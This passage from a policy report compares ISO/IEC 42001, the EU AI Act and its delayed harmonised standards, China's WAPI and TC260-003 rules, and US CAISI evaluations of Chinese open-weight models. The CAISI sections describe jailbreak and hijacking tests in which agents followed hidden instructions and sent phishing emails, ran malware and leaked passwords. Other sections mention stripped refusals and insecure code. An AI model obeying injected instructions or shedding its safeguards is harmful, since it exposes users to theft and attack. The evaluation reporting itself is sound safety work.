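| Test | Methods the company selects | Tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider fixes beforehand |
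| Consequence | Correction, or loss of the certificate | No lawful sale in the EU, with possible fines |

The Act fixes the required property and the consequence of not meeting it much more firmly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. It is less firm about the level required, because words like "appropriate" leave a lot to interpretation. Harmonised standards are supposed to make these terms more precise. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, says the standards should require providers to demonstrate through testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their safeguards work. It accepts that it may be impossible for a standard to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, and asks instead for rules on how providers should choose and justify thresholds.

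A company would therefore still set many of its own levels under the European standards, but it would have to justify them by reference to the people its system could harm, and a public authority could reject its reasoning. This is stronger than ISO/IEC 42001 but much weaker than a fixed numerical limit, such as the 250 g limit for bicycle helmets.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity

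DLA Piper's *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024) predicted that CEN and CENELEC would adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and that it would become a harmonised standard. Agreements between the European and international standards bodies allow such adoption, and European policy prefers international standards where they fit. Adoption would also have suited exporters, who could have used one certificate in Europe and elsewhere.

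The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 and rejected it for this purpose. In its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025, the Commission wrote that the standard and the Act differed fundamentally in how they defined risk and in what their management systems were for. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which may be good or bad for the organisation. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. If an AI system is biased, a lawsuit over it is a risk in ISO's sense because it threatens the company's plans, while the risk under the Act is the harm to the people treated unfairly, whether or not any of them sues.

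The Joint Research Centre had drawn a similar distinction in 2024, finding that international AI standards tended to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI and to focus on those organisations instead of their products. This criticism is somewhat too broad for ISO/IEC 42001, which includes an impact assessment. The Centre acknowledged that a European text could reuse some relevant clauses from the standard.

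The Commission had already asked CEN and CENELEC for new standards in May 2023. According to the Joint Research Centre, the purpose of standards under that request was to ensure "a high level of protection of safety and fundamental rights", though they could also help establish equal conditions of competition. An amended request, M/613, followed in 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten subjects requested, which range from risk management and data quality to cybersecurity and conformity assessment. It also states that the Commission asked for a separate quality management standard because of the mismatch with ISO/IEC 42001.

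The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that a cited standard covers. It shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that challenges a company that follows the standard must show that the company broke the law. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can still use its audit records as evidence, but it has to persuade the authority that they show compliance with the Act.

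The request does not cover the large general-purpose models made by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The Act has separate rules for them, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards to support those rules, according to an updated edition of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

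### A certified company with an unlawful hiring system

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It trained the software on ten years of employers' decisions. In a trial with 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women, the software shortlists 300 men and 180 women, so a woman's chance of being shortlisted is 60% of a man's.

The company's AI policy gives priority to reducing the time employers spend on each vacancy. Its risk criteria accept a gap between men's and women's rates if the lower rate is at least half the higher one. Staff measure the gap every quarter, managers review the figures, and the company keeps complete records. An auditor could conclude that the company has assessed the risk, applied its criteria and followed its procedures. A demanding auditor might object that the impact assessment should have led to a stricter criterion, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains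 no figure to support that objection. The company could get its certificate, just as a helmet maker could get an ISO 9000 certificate while working to a 400 g limit it had set itself.

The Act lists hiring software as a high-risk use, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) confirms. It requires the provider to look for biases in its data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to prevent and reduce them. The company found a large gap and did nothing about it, so it fails this requirement. The authority doesn't have to decide whether the lowest lawful ratio is 70%, 80% or 95%. If the company had reduced the gap and stopped at 85%, the authority would have had a harder case, because the Act sets no figure either.

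The Act sets stricter requirements than ISO/IEC 42001 for what the company must achieve, but not for who checks it. Providers of hiring systems can assess their own compliance before selling them. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces lawmakers' explanations of the 2026 amendments, notes that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III category for which the Act uses outside assessment bodies. Our invented company would have paid an outside auditor for its voluntary certificate and then assessed its own compliance with the Act. An authority might not discover the gap until a rejected applicant complained.

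### Who writes the European standards

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 experts take part, the largest membership of any CEN-CENELEC technical committee. Experts apply through their national standards bodies and work in five groups. By November 2025, JTC 21 had published or started 40 standards, 31 of them intended to support EU law. Some of its experts also sit on the international AI committee, SC 42, and about 20 of SC 42's 82 standards and projects overlap with JTC 21's programme.

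After a working group finishes a draft, the national bodies put it out for public enquiry, in which anyone may comment. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote before publication, and the Commission decides whether to cite the standard. A 2022 law allows only national bodies to make the decisions on standards that the Commission has requested. The Commission had complained that some multinational companies held too many votes, particularly in ETSI.

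Seven Commission officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers when the Commission answered the Ombudsman. They attend meetings and advise on the law, but they do not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, the links between them and the level of detail in the technical requirements. The review's criteria are useful safeguards for safety content, because they say that a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. Hennessy and Mügge heard from members of JTC 21 that officials had spoken up when the work conflicted with the Act, although they treat this evidence cautiously because it comes from a few confidential interviews.

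Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the process. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that it held no official figures on whom the experts represented, but cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

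This is weak evidence of balance. The results are on an internal platform, and the platform's membership list gives only each expert's national standards body, so outsiders cannot check experts' answers against their employers. An "independent" expert may also have corporate clients. Even an accurate headcount would not show who writes the text, since a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting, while an academic may come only occasionally. The Commission argued that industry had to play a central part because the work needs technical expertise and companies will use the standards. Those reasons justify including company engineers, but not keeping their employers' names secret.

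Groups that represent the public have some influence. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards. The consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to the first finished standard. The EU funds these organisations, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, including AI. They have a right to join CEN and CENELEC committees, but some ISO and IEC committees have rejected requests from the trade unions and Small Business Standards to take part. When Europe adopts an international text unchanged, these groups may therefore have been absent from the discussions that produced it.

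The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision of 25 November, which found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also suggested ways to encourage the standards bodies to work more openly.

### How the European texts differ from the international ones

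The first finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. JTC 21's draft went to public enquiry in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. So far, it is the only standard companies can use to claim a presumption of conformity with the Act.

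EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001 mainly in its purpose. A company following EN 18286 organises its procedures around compliance with the Act rather than around its own objectives. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, the enquiry draft, includes an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. Another annex maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company already certified to that standard can reuse much of its paperwork. Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the drafters chose not to make other standards a binding part of the text. Companies can therefore choose how to meet the requirements, but EN 18286 does not bring in tests or limits from other standards.

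EN 18286 is still a management-system standard. It gives a presumption of conformity for the provider's quality management, but not for whether a hiring system is accurate or discriminates. The invented company could adopt it in full and still need to show by other means that its software meets the rest of the Act. JTC 21 has finished a standard for procedures before those for accuracy, data and security, perhaps because procedures were easier to agree on, as with ISO 9000.

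The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has to deal more directly with how a system behaves under attack. The ISO 27000 family of security standards already covers much of the surrounding computer infrastructure, but it doesn't fully cover attacks on the AI itself, such as planting false examples in the training data or designing an input that makes a model give the wrong answer. The Joint Research Centre found that international work on these threats consisted mostly of guidance. It wanted the European standard to set security objectives for the whole system and specify how to verify them through testing.

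How far prEN 18282 does this is not yet public. In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues described only its scope, because the January working draft they used was confidential. They report that the standard covers AI agents that use outside tools, including the danger of letting an agent run any code it writes. But much of the research on attacks against agents appeared too late for the drafters to include. In October 2026 European Parliament Research still listed every standard except EN 18286 as under development.

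CEN and CENELEC have shortened the procedure for six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passes its enquiry vote, they will publish it straight away without a separate formal vote. They are aiming for the last quarter of 2026. Skipping the formal vote removes a chance to weaken the texts, but also a chance to find mistakes in them.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed the AI Act's timetable. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start.

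| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, but not those for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
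| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The postponement is 16 months for hiring systems and a year for AI in regulated products. Its effects may last longer because of an exemption for systems already on the market. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the rules start, it can keep selling that type and model afterwards without meeting them, unless it changes the design significantly. The hypothetical hiring company could launch its software in November 2027 and keep selling it for years under the exemption. Many developers change their software too often to benefit for long, but the exemption gives them a reason to avoid improvements that would count as significant.

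The Omnibus left most of the high-risk requirements in place but postponed the consequences of not meeting them. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems will count as high-risk. They moved AI in machinery to a separate law, which the Commission must amend by August 2028 to provide a consistent level of protection. They also relaxed the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which now requires only measures to help them learn.

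### Why the EU delayed its high-risk rules

The main official reason is that the standards were late, and the evidence for this is strong. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended deadline of August 2025. According to the Omnibus recitals, the lack of standards and guidance and the delays in setting up national authorities would have made compliance much more expensive. Lawmakers cited these problems in 2026, but the Joint Research Centre had already reported in 2024 that work on the standards was slow because experts struggled to agree on new projects and their scope.

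Late standards did not make the postponement legally necessary. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so companies could have tried to comply with the Act directly. The Commission also had the power to write its own "common specifications" to fill the gap, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead. Lawmakers could reasonably have feared that small companies would face heavy costs without a standard to follow, but they chose to address that problem by delaying the Act's protections.

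The way the dates changed also suggests that something besides readiness mattered. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the high-risk rules after the necessary standards and other support became available. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains that 2 December 2027 was to be the latest possible date for Annex III systems. Parliament and the member states dropped the link to readiness and made the latest possible date the fixed start date. Providers of hiring systems will therefore have until December 2027 even if JTC 21 finishes every standard early that year. Lawmakers cited legal certainty as a reason, and companies do find a fixed date easier to plan for, so the change doesn't prove that lawmakers simply wanted more delay.

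European competitiveness policy helps explain why the Omnibus changed more than the timetable. Its recitals cite competitiveness, innovation and lower administrative costs. Late standards cannot explain why lawmakers relaxed the staff training duty or narrowed the definition of a safety component. But lawmakers also added bans on sexual images, so not all of the law is deregulation.

The evidence on industry lobbying is less clear. The recitals cite "experience shared by stakeholders" as one reason for changing the training duty, so outside complaints did influence at least one requirement, but the recitals don't identify the stakeholders. The Observatory's complaint concerned companies' influence on the drafting of standards and does not show that they slowed the work down. Companies also had different interests. A provider with a product ready to sell gains from a delay, especially because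 of the exemption for existing systems, while one that wants to reassure cautious customers may prefer early standards. Lobbying probably added to political support for postponement, but its effect is hard to separate from that of a competitiveness policy justified by many of the same arguments.

American pressure cannot have caused the original delay in drafting, since the Joint Research Centre described the problem before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, but it could have influenced the later decision to postpone. Hennessy and Mügge note that the Trump administration opposes "onerous" AI regulation abroad as well as at home. Neither the recitals on the new dates nor the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman mentions the United States, but this is weak evidence against American influence, because governments seldom announce that they have given in to foreign pressure.

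The most likely explanation is that late standards meant lawmakers had to make a decision, and concern about competitiveness made them more willing to choose a long, fixed delay. The remaining standards will provide a better test of this explanation. If the Commission has cited most of them by late 2027 and lawmakers postpone the rules again, late standards will not explain the second delay.

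## Safety claims used to keep out a foreign competitor

A government can protect its own industry by setting a strict safety requirement, just as it can help exporters by relaxing one. Its motive is hard to judge because the hazard it cites may be real. In 2003, China tried to replace Wi-Fi's security with its own standard. Both China and the United States now make safety claims about AI that affect foreign developers.

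### China's WAPI standard

In December 2003 the Chinese government announced that, from June 2004, all wireless networking equipment sold in China would have to use a domestic security standard called WAPI. Most of the world used Wi-Fi, which follows the 802.11 standards of the IEEE, an international association of engineers. In *China's WAPI Policy*, Cromer (2005) asked whether the mandate was a security measure or protectionism.

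Wi-Fi's first encryption system, WEP, really was unsafe. It made each packet's key by combining a secret shared by the whole network with a 24-bit number that the sender transmitted unencrypted. There are only 16.8 million 24-bit numbers, so a network sending 1,000 packets a second must start repeating them within five hours. An eavesdropper with two packets encrypted under the same key can cancel out the encryption and compare the messages. In 2001 the cryptographers Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir described a worse flaw. Some of the numbers leaked information about the secret, so an attacker who recorded enough traffic could recover it.

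The industry was already fixing WEP's flaws. Equipment with an interim fix, WPA, went on sale in 2003, and the IEEE approved a full replacement, 802.11i, in June 2004, the month the Chinese mandate was due to start. China therefore had a good reason to ban WEP but a much weaker one to ban its successors.

Anyone could download the Wi-Fi standards for free, but WAPI's encryption algorithm was secret. To get it, a foreign manufacturer had to negotiate a licence with one of about two dozen firms that the Chinese government had chosen. Some of those firms were potential competitors, and they could have charged a high price or demanded the manufacturer's own technology in return. Ann Stevenson-Yang, who ran an American industry office in Beijing, said "the real motivator is to promote the interests of certain Chinese companies". She represented firms that stood to lose, but the licensing terms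 support her suspicion. As Cromer points out, the government could have licensed the algorithm itself, on equal terms, to every manufacturer.

Intel announced in March 2004 that it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China. The US trade representative and the secretaries of commerce and state wrote a joint letter to a Chinese vice premier, and in April China agreed to postpone the WAPI mandate indefinitely. Cromer found it unclear whether WAPI was more secure than Wi-Fi, and the dispute ended without anyone settling that question.

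China then tried to make WAPI an international standard by submitting a revised version to ISO for a fast-track ballot alongside the IEEE's 802.11i. National bodies voted on each proposal separately, so both could have passed. According to InformationWeek, 86% supported 802.11i and 22% supported WAPI when voting closed in March 2006. Some members objected that China had developed WAPI in a fairly closed process, had not disclosed parts of the technology, and had made it incompatible with existing equipment.

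China had some grounds for complaining that the process was unfair. During the five-month ballot, the IEEE's working group circulated detailed arguments against WAPI, and several members remarked on the intense lobbying. The IEEE's design was also already on the market, so a vote for WAPI would have caused problems for every country with Wi-Fi equipment. WAPI also had some technical merit, and New Zealand's standards body thought parts of it could be valuable additions to the international standard.

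Still, the margin was so large that lobbying probably didn't decide the result. China published WAPI's cipher, now called SM4, in January 2006, leaving members little time to study it. Cryptographers have examined it since, and ISO and IEC added it to an international encryption standard in 2021. China could probably have won more trust by publishing the cipher for outside review at the start, as it later did with its mobile cipher ZUC.

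### How a real hazard can support a trade barrier

WAPI became a trade barrier because the Chinese rule required a particular Chinese design, so foreign equipment failed however secure it was. Outsiders could not show that their own designs were as good, because they could not examine the Chinese one. A rule meant only to prevent eavesdropping could have required that an attacker with a certain amount of recorded traffic and computing time be unable to recover the key. 802.11i could have met that requirement, and perhaps WAPI too.

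So the government named a real hazard, chose a test that its rivals would fail, and kept outsiders from checking the comparison, all without needing to say anything false about Wi-Fi.

A testing office can get a similar result by using valid tests selectively. Suppose two AI models are equally safe overall, and each does better on 10 of 20 valid tests. If the office publishes only the 10 on which the domestic model does better, every number will be accurate, but readers will wrongly conclude that the foreign model is much more dangerous. The office could also compare a new domestic model with an old foreign one, or publish weaknesses only for foreign products. It can guard against suspicion of bias by fixing its list of tests in advance, publishing every result and letting others repeat the tests.

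### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

The US government's AI testing office, then called CAISI, published a series of evaluations of Chinese models in 2025 and 2026. The Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The evaluations include American models for comparison.

| Chinese model | Published | Main American comparisons | Safety and security tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|
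| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Hijacking, jailbreaks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | None |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Hijacking, jailbreaks, refusal of cyber and biology requests |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Leading American cyber models | Whether safeguards stopped attacks |

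In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. With this jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow the hidden instructions. In the simulation, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

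NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement of these results, also promoted American products. It reported that one American model cost 35% less to run than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the findings showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, which doesn't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general.

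The December evaluation, of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, covered ability, censorship and popularity. CAISI emphasised that the model lagged behind leading American ones. In the same evaluation, Kimi beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on seven of the eight ability benchmarks, and beat all the American models on one mathematics test. A company looking for a model to run on its own servers would have found the comparison with gpt-oss more useful than the one CAISI emphasised.

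For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used item response theory, a method from school testing, to combine results from different benchmarks. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were about 14 times better. On a task that DeepSeek solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

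The estimate depends on the tasks. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek scored 96 or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested that it was only about two months behind American models. CAISI (2026) reported that it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. A dated public list would let outsiders confirm this. CAISI also published a result that favoured the Chinese product, finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

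The results for GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a hijacking test using 31 publicly known attacks. For each model, testers found the attack that worked best on practice scenarios, then used it on new ones. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also appeared to hold out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that an automated system designed for it, though not as long as the closed American models.

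GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of the ten tasks that required building working exploits for software flaws without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Britain's participation makes it less likely that the United States shaped the result to suit its own companies, although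 Britain is a close ally.

### How far others can check the results

Outsiders can repeat part of this work, because they can download the Chinese models and ExploitBench, the exploit-building test, is public. CAISI has also published its additions to AgentDojo, a public hijacking test. But the hijacking and refusal tests for GLM-5.2 are private, as is PortBench. Outsiders also can't reproduce some of the American models' scores, because CAISI measured the closed models' abilities on versions that had some safeguards turned off and aren't available to the public.

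Developers can train a model on public test questions, by accident or to raise its score, so there is good reason to keep some questions private. But this also prevents a developer from showing that a test was unfair. Even public tests can produce slightly different scores. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment with Britain six days later, perhaps because the set-ups differed.

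How CAISI treated safeguards matters more. For the refusal and hijacking tests, it ran American models with everything their developers normally provide, including separate filters that block dangerous requests. It ran the Chinese models alone, as a company would if it downloaded them and added nothing. This is a fair comparison for a company choosing between an American online service and a Chinese model on its own servers. It doesn't show whether Z.ai's own online service is less safe than OpenAI's. CAISI did not test Z.ai's service and said the results might differ.

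In other ways CAISI took care to be fair to GLM-5.2. It used the settings recommended by the developer, Z.ai, along with a special Z.ai prompt that raised mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check for mistakes.

### Criticism of the choice of tests

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's 2025 evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes AI models without the usual refusals, and so has an interest in the argument, but several of the objections are reasonable. Nobody outside CAISI could verify the private benchmarks. CAISI looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias. It also left out older American models and two well-known families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral.

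Hartford asks for a comparison with open models but overlooks that CAISI included one, gpt-oss. Still, one model is too few to show whether DeepSeek's weaknesses came from its Chinese origin, its open weights or its developer's priorities. Hartford favours the last explanation and says that DeepSeek spent less on safety training.

Hartford also accepts the most important safety finding, that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak. A hijacked agent that sends a customer's password to a thief does the same harm whatever the developer's nationality, budget or level of care. The measured weakness is therefore a good reason to be careful with these models and to add the filters that Hartford recommends. It would justify excluding Chinese models as a group only if they all shared the weakness, and GLM-5.2's results suggest that they don't.

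Those results are also evidence against the harsher protectionism charge, that the test was designed to make Chinese models fail, because one Chinese model blocked every public hijacking attack.

Other testers have since found similar dangers in Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got round its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but did not work against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so their comparison needs outside confirmation. In tests by Irregular, a private security firm, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).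 Japan's AI Safety Institute also published an evaluation, and the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's.

These tests support the finding that GLM-5.3 is a capable hacking tool. Only Anthropic's addresses whether its safeguards are weaker than an American competitor's.

### China's rules for generative AI

Chinese regulators also test AI models for safety, but they define the hazard differently. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in China have had to follow interim measures, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published TC260-003, a technical document that sets exact numerical requirements for the assessment.

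TC260-003 first sets limits for the training data. A developer must check each source before collecting from it and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal or unhealthy". After collection, the developer must check the data again and leave it out of training if it exceeds the same limit. For the final assessment, people read at least 4,000 items drawn at random from all the training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software also screens at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable.

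A sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate the rate of a common fault accurately, however big the collection is. If 4% of the data is unacceptable, the sample will usually show between 3.4% and 4.6%. But it can easily miss rare material. If one document in 10,000 contains useful instructions for making a poison, a collection of a billion documents has 100,000 of them, yet the chance that the sample contains none is 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 67%. Even if a reader finds one, it counts as a single failure, and the developer can have 160 failures and still pass.

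TC260-003 also requires tests of the finished model's answers. The developer must write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and test the model on a sample of at least 1,000, and 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions in a set that it should refuse. To discourage blanket refusal, it may refuse no more than 5% of the questions in a set that it should answer, which include some about China's political system and history.

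Eight of the 31 risks come under "core socialist values", which cover inciting subversion and damaging the country's image, as well as promoting terrorism and spreading obscenity. Nine concern discrimination, and the last two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. A developer must write at least 50 questions for each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the others. The minimum is therefore 400 questions about core socialist values, but only 40 about accuracy and reliability in sensitive services.

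TC260-003 tells developers to pay attention to the risk that AI might deceive people, copy itself, or be misused to make malware or biological or chemical weapons. But it only names these dangers and omits the other parts of a safety requirement, including a test and a pass mark.

Part of the confusion comes from the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", including state security. A certificate of *anquan* could mean that a model gives sound medical advice, avoids criticism of the Communist Party, or both. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in September 2024 and revised a year later, covers an even wider range of risks, from faulty algorithms and cyberattacks to weapons and loss of human control over AI. The framework is guidance, so it does not supply the missing levels and tests.

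American evaluators also combine political content with security. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI counted how often models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched the party's talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. An answer that gives Beijing's account of a disputed event counts against a model in CAISI's assessment but could help it in the Chinese one. Inaccurate answers are a real problem for anyone who relies on them, but a buyer worried about hijacking or weapons needs separate results for those risks.

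It is harder to say how far the Chinese rules keep out foreign competitors. Chinese companies must pass the same assessment, and the pass marks are public, but outsiders can't repeat an assessment because developers and regulators keep the questions and scores private. TC260-003 also required a company that built its service on someone else's model to use one registered with the authorities, which ruled out unregistered foreign models, however safe they were. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so the rule has probably cost them few sales.

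A full national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced TC260-003 in November 2025. It takes the same general approach, with checks on training data and on the model's answers. It is formally only recommended, but a developer that needs registration has a strong reason to follow it.

### The House chairs' report on Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, they compare the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which American networks bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

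The chairs' main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, but said it could move away from most of the others much faster. The committees accepted that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

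The investigation has explicit commercial aims. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees also examined whether American developers offer a good enough alternative to "cheap, capable China-based" models. One of the report's five findings concerns price and performance, and another accuses Chinese developers of copying American models by collecting their answers on a large scale. Such copying would harm American companies, but it wouldn't make a Chinese model more dangerous to its users.

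The safety evidence is stronger than these commercial complaints might suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises research cited by the chairs in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. In another result, testers cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to 3–6% for an estimated $4,400.

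*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the chairs' 12 recommendations: barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, recording where models come from, testing Chinese models systematically and building American open-weight models.

The proposed ban would do little to stop people removing safeguards. A criminal can download Z.ai's model and remove its refusals whether or not a federal contractor uses it. Attackers can do the same to American open-weight models. CAISI acknowledged that users can get round the safeguards of any open-weight model they host themselves. An American programme would therefore spread the same danger unless its models were less capable of harm or harder to alter.

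The ban fits the evidence on insecure code better, because a contractor could put that code into a government system. The chairs also argue that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. If a hostile government could hide harmful behaviour from every available test, it would be reasonable to exclude a model from the most sensitive uses because of its origin. But this argument applies to every Chinese model, including those that pass all the tests, and outsiders can't examine some of the evidence, which is in a classified annex.

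Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) had already called the investigation politically driven. Global Times is a state newspaper and has an interest in the dispute. Even so, others besides the chairs have combined the two aims. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would both promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

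### Telling a safety finding from a trade measure

Motives are a poor guide because officials often want both safety and sales. These questions have answers that outsiders can look for.

| Question | WAPI mandate | CAISI's evaluations | China's TC260-003 | House chairs' proposed ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could a foreign product pass by becoming safer? | No, it needed the Chinese design | Yes | Only in part, because political answers and registration also count | No, origin decides |
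| Do domestic products face the same test? | Yes, but foreign firms needed licences from rivals | Yes, as comparisons | Yes | No |
| Can outsiders repeat the test? | No | In part | The method, but not the official assessment | Some of the evidence |
| Does the remedy address the hazard? | More than it needed to | CAISI's findings impose none | For common content, but not for rare dangerous material | For insecure code, but not for stripped safeguards |

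The most useful question is whether a developer could meet the requirement by making its model safer, because the answer separates a requirement for safety from a preference for a country. Z.ai could improve its model's refusals on biology and get a better result from CAISI next time, but the chairs' proposal would still bar the model from federal contract work unless a waiver was granted.

A safety measurement can also be judged separately from the argument it is used to support. CAISI's 94% jailbreak figure is a safety finding about R1-0528, but Lutnick used it to argue against foreign AI as a whole. A buyer in a third country could accept the figure, reject his conclusion and ask for the same test on every model it was considering, including American ones.

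## Trade rules and trade deals that limit national safety requirements

A government that suspects a foreign safety rule is meant to protect local firms can challenge it at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The same WTO rules also limit requirements that are genuinely meant for safety, and they give international standards enough legal weight to make their content worth contesting. Trade deals between particular countries add further limits, some of which apply directly to software.

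### What the WTO agreement requires

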